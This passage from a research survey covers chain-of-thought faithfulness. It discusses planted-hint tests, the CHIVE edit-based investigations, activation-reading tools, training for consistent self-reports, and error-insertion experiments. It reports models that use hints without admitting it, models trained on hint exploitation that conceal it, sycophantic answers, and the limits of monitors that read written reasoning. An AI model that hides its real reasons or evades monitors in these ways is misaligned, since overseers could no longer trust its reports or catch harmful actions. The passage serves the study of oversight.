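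Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention cues more often than earlier models did. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put black squares beside the correct answers to easy questions at the start of the prompt, then put one beside an option of the real question. When the square changed the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models without such training, mentioned it 3% of the time. Among three reasoning models, one from the Qwen family mentioned it 17% of the time, DeepSeek's 25% and Gemini 35%.

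Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in 2025. *Lie to Me* reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Chen's team also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### Rates in newer models

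In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six categories of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the hint. The table covers the five hints that added text.

| Hint | Answers that switched to the hint | Share acknowledged |
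|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt that look like an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen's team, but this is poor evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were different, and the provider may have updated the model.

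Young suggests that models admit to using hints about breaking rules more readily than they admit to social pressure. That conclusion isn't reliable, because in his automated pipeline's results the admission rate was highest, at 97.3%, for the professor hint, the one of the five that applies social pressure. The pipeline also often disagreed with the Sonnet judge.

The test also needs an estimate of how often models would switch to the hinted answer by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature zero, and counted every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint. Some of those switches would have happened anyway. The sixth kind of hint gives a rough idea of how many, because it added no text and only moved the target option to the top of the list. It produced 186 switches in the same number of runs. Accidental switches should be excluded,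 because the hint had no effect for the chain of thought to report. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were accidental, and none of those chains of thought credited the hint, the true rate of crediting the hint in that row would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

Whether the tester reads the chain of thought or the final answer makes an even larger difference. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it than a developer who can read the chain of thought.

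A hint also has to influence a model's answer before anyone can test whether the model admits to using it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than Anthropic's earlier models did, and hardly at all in some settings. This is good behavior, but it leaves few cases to examine, and those few may be unusual.

### When the hint is a good reason

A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model that follows it may be doing nothing wrong. Suppose a model is 60% sure of A and gives the other three options about 13% each. It then learns that an expert has chosen B. The expert is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A become 0.133 × 0.9 to 0.6 × 0.033, or 6 to 1. In this setup, the model should follow the expert whenever it is less than 90% sure of its own answer. Young's models got between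 49% and 89% of the graduate-level science questions right without hints, so deferring to a real expert would often have been sensible.

This is a good objection to calling every switch a failure, but the faithfulness test doesn't require that. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) explicitly take no position on which evidence a model should rely on, and ask only whether the chain of thought shows what it did rely on. A student who copies an answer from a reliable friend may be right to trust the friend, but a page of calculation written afterwards still misleads the teacher about where the answer came from. The teacher would want to know that, particularly if the friend turned out to be wrong.

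One finding suggests that models also leave good reasons out of their explanations. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps it mentions a hint mainly when the hint conflicts with its own work. If so, readers would get little warning that an answer relied on a hint when the hint seemed to fit that work.

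### Useful without being complete

No explanation mentions everything that affected a decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers are wrong to treat every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, because this assumes that a model's computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps. On this view, an omission may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. The argument is convincing for minor influences but weaker for a hint that changed the answer by itself, since that is the first thing a reader would want to know.

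METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, makes a more practical version of the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that developers who monitor a model need enough information to catch dangerous behavior, but don't need a full record of its thinking. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad a model uses for tasks that require planning or remembering intermediate results. If the model can't do a task without the scratchpad, the work should appear there.

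METR tested this with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. This fits the results on planted hints, because a model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any reasoning. The finding is therefore reassuring only about influences that take some reasoning to use. A refund agent could favor certain surnames without writing anything about them, and a shop would most want to find this kind of influence.

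Reading a model's reasoning also doesn't show which parts of it affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps in a model's solution to a geometry problem, each suggesting that the model may have made an error. The earlier step didn't change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, but the later one raised it from about 52% to 94%. Models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed.

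### Explanations as predictions

Planting hints only tests whether a model reports influences that the tester thought of. A more general test measures how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on edited inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. "I paid because the lamp was broken" scores well if it leads a reader to expect the agent to refuse payment for an intact lamp, and the agent does refuse.

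The reader might have expected the refusal without seeing the chain of thought, so the test needs a comparison. Hase and Potts use two simulators, models that try to predict the answer to the edited question. Both see the original question and answer, but only one sees the chain of thought. The value of the chain of thought is the accuracy of the simulator that reads it minus the accuracy of the one that doesn't. It is negative when a misleading chain of thought makes predictions worse.

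The score depends on the simulator's ability as well as the explanation. A strong simulator may already predict most answers without the explanation, which leaves little room for improvement, while a weak one may not work out what a good explanation implies. The score also depends on the choice of edits, because an account of how the agent treats broken lamps doesn't help predict what it would do with a late delivery.

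### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Such tests need many behaviors whose causes someone has checked. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system for producing them. Karvonen worked on it in the Anthropic Fellows Program with three Anthropic researchers. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

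CHIVE takes 30 responses from a model to each prompt. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and flags surprising behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior for the rest of the investigation. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting another 30 responses each time. Another model answers the question for every response to measure how each edit changes the frequency of the behavior. A judge then scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

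In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, then adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly but usually concluded that the range was 2 to 9, as if "max" really were the maximum. The agent's experiments included these edits.

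| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Model told to look for bugs | 43% |

Renaming the parameters doesn't change what the function returns, so the edits were irrelevant, yet they changed the model's output. The fall from 26 wrong responses in 30 to 1 in 30 is about twelve standard errors. The results from other names are even better evidence, because the error became more common the more strongly the names suggested a range. Removing the surrounding program, as a control, made no clear difference.

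The table also shows why Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as correct. The agent reported that it had refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to seem helpful. But telling Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate, a change of about four standard errors. Renaming the parameters had a larger effect, but the instruction clearly mattered too, whatever the reason. The researchers therefore use only the measured results of the edits in their evaluations.

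CHIVE can also catch unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) had done this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by looking for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" CHIVE finds more varied cases. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, describing it in its chain of thought as a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, though its popularity had not changed.

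### Testing tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether looking at a model's activations helps explain its behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Opus then estimated the probability that the claim was true. True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by no more than 15. Each false claim had seemed plausible enough for the investigating agent to test.

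In some runs, Opus could also send up to five requests to a tool that reads the target model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The researchers did not allow tools that alter the prompt or the activations, because using one could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict.

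The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma and includes repeats of the test with two other predictors. The score is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
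| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The conclusion stayed the same with more requests per claim, different instructions and another target model. Members of the team had helped to develop two of the three tools, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

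The tools' output did affect the predictors' answers. After consulting the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, leaving overall accuracy roughly unchanged. The tool usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but both were already visible in the transcript. Its descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 3 of the 479 true claims examined.

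In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to call a tool that looks up channels on Twitch, a video-streaming site. The user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default value in another tool's description. Changing that default removed the behavior. But the autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. The predictor without the autoencoder had found that "xqc" appeared nowhere in the prompt outside the other tool's description.

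### What the negative result leaves open

On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading too much into this. Anthropic uses similar tools to examine its models before release, usually on questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested only questions that could be settled that way, because they needed an answer key. Most of the behaviors they tested were also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would make its activations easier to interpret.

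Anthropic's examiners also often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was hiding something. The test covered only causes, but the researchers point out that claims about beliefs tend to imply causal claims. For example, saying that a model thought its bypass of a permission check was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief.

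The paper lists other limits. The information might be present in the activations but require better tools to extract, or finding it might require examining the network's connections. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them. The paper concludes that its results neither invalidate nor validate the usual uses of these tools, and that causal claims based on the tools' output are only suggestive for now.

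That seems fair, though the result should still lower confidence in such claims. Earlier studies that found these tools useful mostly involved models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. Such training tends to leave traces in the activations that don't come from the prompt, so a search for anything out of place can succeed. In ordinary behavior, the cause is often a detail of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which one. Anyone who reports a finding from such a tool should also report what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone.

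### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They gave a model one of its own transcripts and a description of an edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B this way, on over 36,000 examples each. Both then did much better on investigations that were not in their training data, including some based on a different source of prompts, and scored about as well as Opus 4.8 did when given the same transcripts.

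The models also got better at predicting the effect of planted hints, which were not part of the training. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion about a personal quarrel, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where removing the hint did change the answer and 9% of those where it did not. With hints added to exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, a much weaker result. The larger model had almost always predicted no change, and after training it still reported only 11% of the real effects in the quarrels and 45% in the exam questions.

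A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has some access to its own workings, or because it has learned how such models usually behave. To find out which, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the training evidently taught them something that another model could learn equally well. The question isn't settled, because other researchers tested the same two models with planted hints and found signs of privileged access to their own workings.

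Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. When other models used these explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weak models' predictions improved but the strong models' predictions got worse. The explanations had become specific and confident but were often wrong.

### Making reports and behavior agree

Hase and Potts train a model's chain of thought. They give the model questions with planted hints and check whether a simulator can use the chain of thought to predict the model's answer when the hint is removed. If the simulator fails, the model rewrites its chain of thought to explicitly mention the hint's influence. Hase and Potts then train the model to imitate the rewrites that lead the simulator to the right prediction and to avoid the originals.

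In one test question, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that eating it was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it wrote that people usually judge such disregard unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered no. The answer is as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now see why the model gave it.

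On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of the hint's real effects that a monitor could detect from the chain of thought rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to confess every time. The method did not work as well on hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts combine the detection rate and the false alarm rate into one score,

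G = √( detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) ).

For one model, this rose from 34% to 72% on hints favoring an option, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one. With more general edits, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. The researchers also saw no transfer between training on hints and training on general edits. These results look more like learned habits of disclosure than a general ability to report reasons.

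Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making agreement of this kind a standard goal of training. A simple version of their objective is to maximize

L + λ · E[φ],

where L measures ordinary performance and φ is 0 when a model's description of itself matches its behavior on related inputs and −1 when it doesn't. E[φ] is the average over sampled outputs, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Training can raise φ by changing the description to fit the behavior, or by changing the behavior to fit the description. The second could be welcome if a model describes itself as fairer than it is.

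A model can be consistent without being useful. A refund agent that pays every claim, and says it does, gets a perfect φ. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend training for ordinary performance at the same time, which is why the objective includes L. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

It can be hard to tell whether training has improved a model's reports or just made its behavior easier to describe. On two of the four sets of questions that Hase and Potts used for general edits, the simulator that never saw the chain of thought improved as well, because the model's answers had become more predictable. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behavior almost unchanged while it learned to answer questions about itself. The model's predictions were no better than without the penalty, but using such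 a penalty lets a tester be more confident that any improvement is in the reports.

Even then, a report can correctly predict the effect of every edit without stating what produced the answer. Suppose a prompt says that a professor chose B, and the model copies the professor without working on the question. Without the hint, the model would work through the question and still answer B. The professor's opinion produced the original answer, yet the training would penalise a chain of thought that led the simulator to expect a different answer without the hint. Black's chip in Frankfurt's example raises the same difficulty, because knowing what would have happened otherwise isn't enough to identify what caused the actual outcome.

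Such training therefore rewards accurate reports of what would change the answer. These reports are often faithful too, and they may be all someone needs to decide whether to trust a refund agent with next month's requests. But they could mislead someone investigating why the agent made a particular payment whenever there were two reasons for it, each sufficient on its own.

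## Changing the written reasoning midway

To find out whether the steps in a chain of thought had any effect on the answer, a tester can stop the model partway, change a sentence in its reasoning and let it carry on. A planted hint doesn't show this, though it can reveal that the chain of thought left out something that affected the answer.

Suppose the refund agent has written, "The photo shows a cracked base, so the lamp arrived broken." The tester changes this to "The photo shows no damage, so the lamp arrived intact" and sees whether the agent still issues the refund. If the decision changes, it depended on that step.

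### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways to test whether the reasoning was post hoc, meaning written after the answer was already settled.

| Edit | What the tester does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer | Whether the answer was already settled at that point |
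| Inserted error | Puts a mistake in one sentence and lets the model write the rest | Whether the answer depends on what the sentence says |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | Whether extra computing time helps by itself |

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

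The model depended on its reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on a set of algebra problems, but in fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer 96% of the easiest science questions without reasoning. A model's answers can evidently depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but cutting it short had more effect there than on any other task except algebra.

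Inserted errors had a larger effect than truncation on all eight tasks. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model regenerated the rest of its reasoning at a temperature of 0.8. Rerunning the model from the unedited sentence would measure this noise.

Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, and filler didn't improve it, so neither hidden codes nor extra computing time seemed to explain why reasoning helped. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes a different filler test, in which the tester replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. This criterion is generous because a misleading argument can also change the answer.

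### Letting the model write its own alternative

A model may treat an inserted sentence differently from one it would have written itself. Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) inserted a confident statement of a wrong answer into Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to word problems. The model stopped writing in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it took the statement as its final answer. This shows how the model responds to such statements, but little about the role of its ordinary reasoning.

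Resampling avoids this problem. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, removed a sentence and had the model continue from that point 100 times, writing its own replacement each time. They compared the final answers with those from 100 runs that kept the sentence. Because a replacement often says much the same thing, they counted only the runs in which it differed enough in meaning. Their measure of a sentence's importance is

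D = Σ p′(a) log( p′(a)/p(a) ),

where p(a) is the probability of answer a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) is its probability when a different sentence takes its place. D is zero if the replacement makes no difference. If the model answers 19 in 90% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, and gives one other answer the rest of the time, D is about 1.03.

They applied this to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten difficult math problems. They also used truncation, cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an answer. Calculations mattered most under truncation, while sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more under resampling.

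One problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the methods might disagree. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three, so the answer is 19. If a model decides to check the leading digit, it will probably also subtract one from 20. Truncation would attribute much of the result to the subtraction, because the answer changes there, whereas resampling could attribute it to the decision to check.

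*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that after a sentence is removed from a model's chain of thought, the model often writes the same idea again later, so a single replacement can make a step look less important than it is. The paper therefore repeats the intervention until the idea is absent from the whole chain of thought, and then measures the effect.

### Which steps a reader would pick out

Du and colleagues define a step's importance differently. They take the probability that the model reaches its final answer after writing the step, and subtract the probability just before writing it. They call the difference the step's advantage.

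A step can be important to the answer and still have almost no advantage. Suppose a model writes a certain step in 95% of runs, and reaches its answer 90% of the time with the step and 30% of the time without it. Just before the step, its chance of reaching the answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87%. Writing the step raises this to 90%, an advantage of only 3 points, because the model was already almost certain to write it. Replacing the step would lower the chance from 90% to 30%, a drop of 60 points.

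In solutions by a small model with its extended reasoning switched off, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points. This means most of the other steps were predictable or had little effect, not that the solutions could do without them.

The readers in this study were other language models. Du and colleagues trained some of them to identify the consequential steps, then looked at the 0.5% of steps each one ranked highest. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential. In solutions with a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, although measurement noise would have allowed about 72%. The errors in a failed solution may be easier to see. For a correct solution, even a trained reader usually couldn't tell from the text which steps had changed the model's chances of success.

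### Ignoring, correcting or following an error

Jia and Mu ran a much larger experiment with inserted errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, removed everything after it, and made the model continue. In one of their examples, someone with five apples buys three more. The altered step says that she buys seven, for a total of 12. There are three possible outcomes:

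- The model ignores the error and concludes that she has eight apples.
- It corrects the error, pointing out that the problem says three.
- It follows the error and answers 12.

They used seven kinds of edit. Two changed a number or an arithmetic operation, and the other five introduced false statements in words, such as ruling out the correct option or reversing a conclusion. The main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of more difficult reasoning tasks). All figures are percentages.

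| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Whether a response is labelled as ignoring the error or correcting it depends heavily on the judge's instructions. For example, a model that uses the right number without mentioning the wrong one could be given either label. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions on the cases where the model hadn't followed the error, and the share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 cases read many of the supposed corrections as ignored errors, so the figures in the "corrected" column are probably too high.

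The "followed" column doesn't depend on those instructions, because it counts wrong final answers. But on BIG-Bench Hard, the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a small random sample, the two people found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels, so the 40.9% in the table is probably much too high. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets stayed the same.

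### Difficulty or type of edit

Errors in the hardest set may have had more effect because the questions were harder or because the edits were different. In the main experiment, only GSM8K received numerical edits. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations of difficulty and edit type, using arithmetic with many steps as the hard task. The table gives the percentage of errors that the model followed.

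| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement in words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

The harder task raised the rate by about 61 points for numerical edits and 12 points for verbal ones. Making the wrong number more or less obvious hardly changed the results, so the size of the error doesn't explain the difference.

Jia and Mu calculate that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the type of edit for 0.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the 46-point difference between types of edit in the right-hand column. In their calculation, the hardest level contains only numerical edits, so some of the effect of the type of edit is attributed to difficulty. When they put all of BIG-Bench Hard in one level, difficulty's share was still 97.1%. But a wrong number clearly does more damage when the task is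 a calculation.

They consider the comparison within MMLU their cleanest evidence, because all its questions have four options and received the same kinds of edits. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it got 93% of the questions right. It followed 52.2% in college mathematics, where it got 36% right.

Even this comparison may partly reflect lucky guesses. A model that knew about 15% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 36% on four-option questions, and more than half of its correct answers would be guesses. Almost any disturbance might change those guesses, and since the study keeps only correct answers, any change would make them wrong. None of the seven edits is a paraphrase, so the study doesn't measure how often a harmless rewording would have the same effect. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1.7% of the new words in an edit reappeared when the model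 "followed" it, compared with 0.8% when the model ignored it. This difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence that the error itself caused the wrong answers.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, which followed 12.4% of errors on GSM8K and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 followed far fewer, 5.1% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu suggest its training taught it to check its work. However, they edited the numbered steps this model writes after its extended reasoning. If that reasoning was still in its context, the model could have taken the answer from there. They didn't test any model with 70 billion parameters or more.

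### Predicting the outcome from activations

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an error. An early version was 99.9% accurate, but this was misleading because the labels came from a keyword rule that depended partly on the type of edit, which the probe had learned to recognize. When a language model assigned the labels instead, accuracy fell to 75%.

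The best probe for detecting ignored errors was right 79.4% of the time, about 12 points better than always guessing "ignored". On 198 cases labeled by a person, it scored 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "ignored". The activations probably contain some information about what the model will do, but much of the apparent accuracy depends on the labels.

The researchers tried to control the outcome by adding the pattern that a probe had associated with following errors to the model's activations as it wrote, or subtracting it. This had no clear effect. None of 726 runs in which the model had ignored the error changed to a wrong answer, and random patterns had just as much effect. Combining eight patterns at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. A pattern that predicts a model's behavior may therefore have little influence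 on it.

### Kinds of error in larger models

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) provides some evidence on larger models. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asked for the rest. They altered this partial solution in five ways. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the unaltered version.

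| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed units | False claim about the author's view | Missing steps | Extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
| GPT 5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Arithmetic errors did by far the most damage, mainly in small models. Given "40 − 7 = 89", Gemini 3 Flash labelled the 89 a typo and used 33. The paper's abstract reports losses of 20% to 30% from changed units even for the largest models, but in its results no large model lost more than 8 points.

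A change of units isn't really an error, either. One altered solution says that eight sessions of 30 minutes make 14,400 seconds, which is true. Some questions don't say which unit to use, so an answer in seconds may be correct even though the scoring marks it wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves advise caution about these results.

Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points from arithmetic errors here, but followed only 12.4% of errors on the same set of problems in Jia and Mu's experiment. The studies differ in several ways, including which problems they kept from that set and where the solutions came from. Aravindan and Kejriwal used solutions supplied with the problems, while Jia and Mu edited the model's own. When a model is asked to complete someone else's solution, the request may reasonably count as evidence that the solution so far is sound. Following an error then partly measures how much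 the model relies on the person who supplied the solution.

### Early and late steps

The effect of an error also depends on where it appears in the reasoning. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through, 27.4% of those placed halfway and 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, seem to find the opposite. They also corrupt one step and remove the later ones, but then measure the model's confidence in the correct answer immediately. If m is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative, their measure is

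100 × ( m_clean − m_corrupt ) / |m_clean|.

A fall in the gap from 4 to 1 gives a result of 75, and a negative result means the corrupted reasoning made the model more confident in the correct answer. The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. According to the paper, influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through and then falls sharply.

The paper's detailed results are less uniform. On GSM8K, the peak was at step 5 or 6 of 8. But on a logic task with 16 steps, the peak was at the final step for two of the three models, so no decline could follow. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a step's low score might only mean that the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer.

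The two studies can both be right because they let the model do different things after the edit. A late error may be the last thing the model reads if it has to answer at once, while an early error has more steps to spread through if the model can go on reasoning. Gemma followed 19.7% of errors when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more did. These comparisons mix harder and easier tasks, so position doesn't account for all of the difference.

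### Two readings of an ignored error

When a model ignores an altered step, its answer didn't depend on that step. Ignoring the step can be the right response. In the apple example, the problem says that she buys three apples, so a model that answers eight has kept to the facts of the problem. A model that answers 12 does depend on its written reasoning, but it responds badly to the reasons because it lets its own text override those facts.

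A model that ignores the error hasn't necessarily used the facts, because it may have memorized the answer or reached it by a shortcut. The tester can check by editing the problem too. Suppose the problem now says that she buys four apples, while the altered step still says seven. A model that works from the problem will answer nine, and one that has memorized the original will still answer eight.

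The refund agent needs the same two tests. If the tester changes the agent's note to say that the lamp is intact and the agent still pays, it may have looked at the photo again, or it may pay every claim. The tester can find out which by replacing the photo with one of an intact lamp.

Some steps can't be checked against the original problem. If the agent has written down the result of a long calculation, it must either rely on that figure or redo the work. If it ignores a change to the figure, it has probably repeated the calculation or never needed it. Jia and Mu also point out that their test measures only whether the text affects the answer. A model might work out the answer internally and then describe that process accurately, and the description would be faithful even though it didn't affect the answer.

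### When monitors can rely on written reasoning

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring. They argue that a monitor learns nothing from the written reasoning on easy tasks, because the model ignores it, and that on hard tasks the model follows an error before a monitor can intervene.

Both halves seem too strong. An accurate description is useful to a monitor even if the model didn't need to write it, though editing the text can't show that the description is accurate. A monitor can often act in time on hard tasks, because the shop's software can hold a payment until another model has read the agent's reasoning. Jia and Mu accept that a monitor could catch errors if it acts before the model commits to an answer.

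Emmons and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful finding in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. As Du and colleagues summarize it, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. METR's experiments with clues suggest the same. A developer can roughly test whether a model needs written reasoning by having it do the task without any. If it succeeds, it could have done the task, or caused harm, without writing anything revealing.

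As models improve, fewer tasks are hard for them. Du and colleagues found that, on sets of math problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was likely to reach the right answer from the first step of its solution onwards 25% of the time, compared with 39% for a model with 8 billion. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks they tested. A stronger model may therefore do more without its written reasoning, including some things that a monitor should catch.

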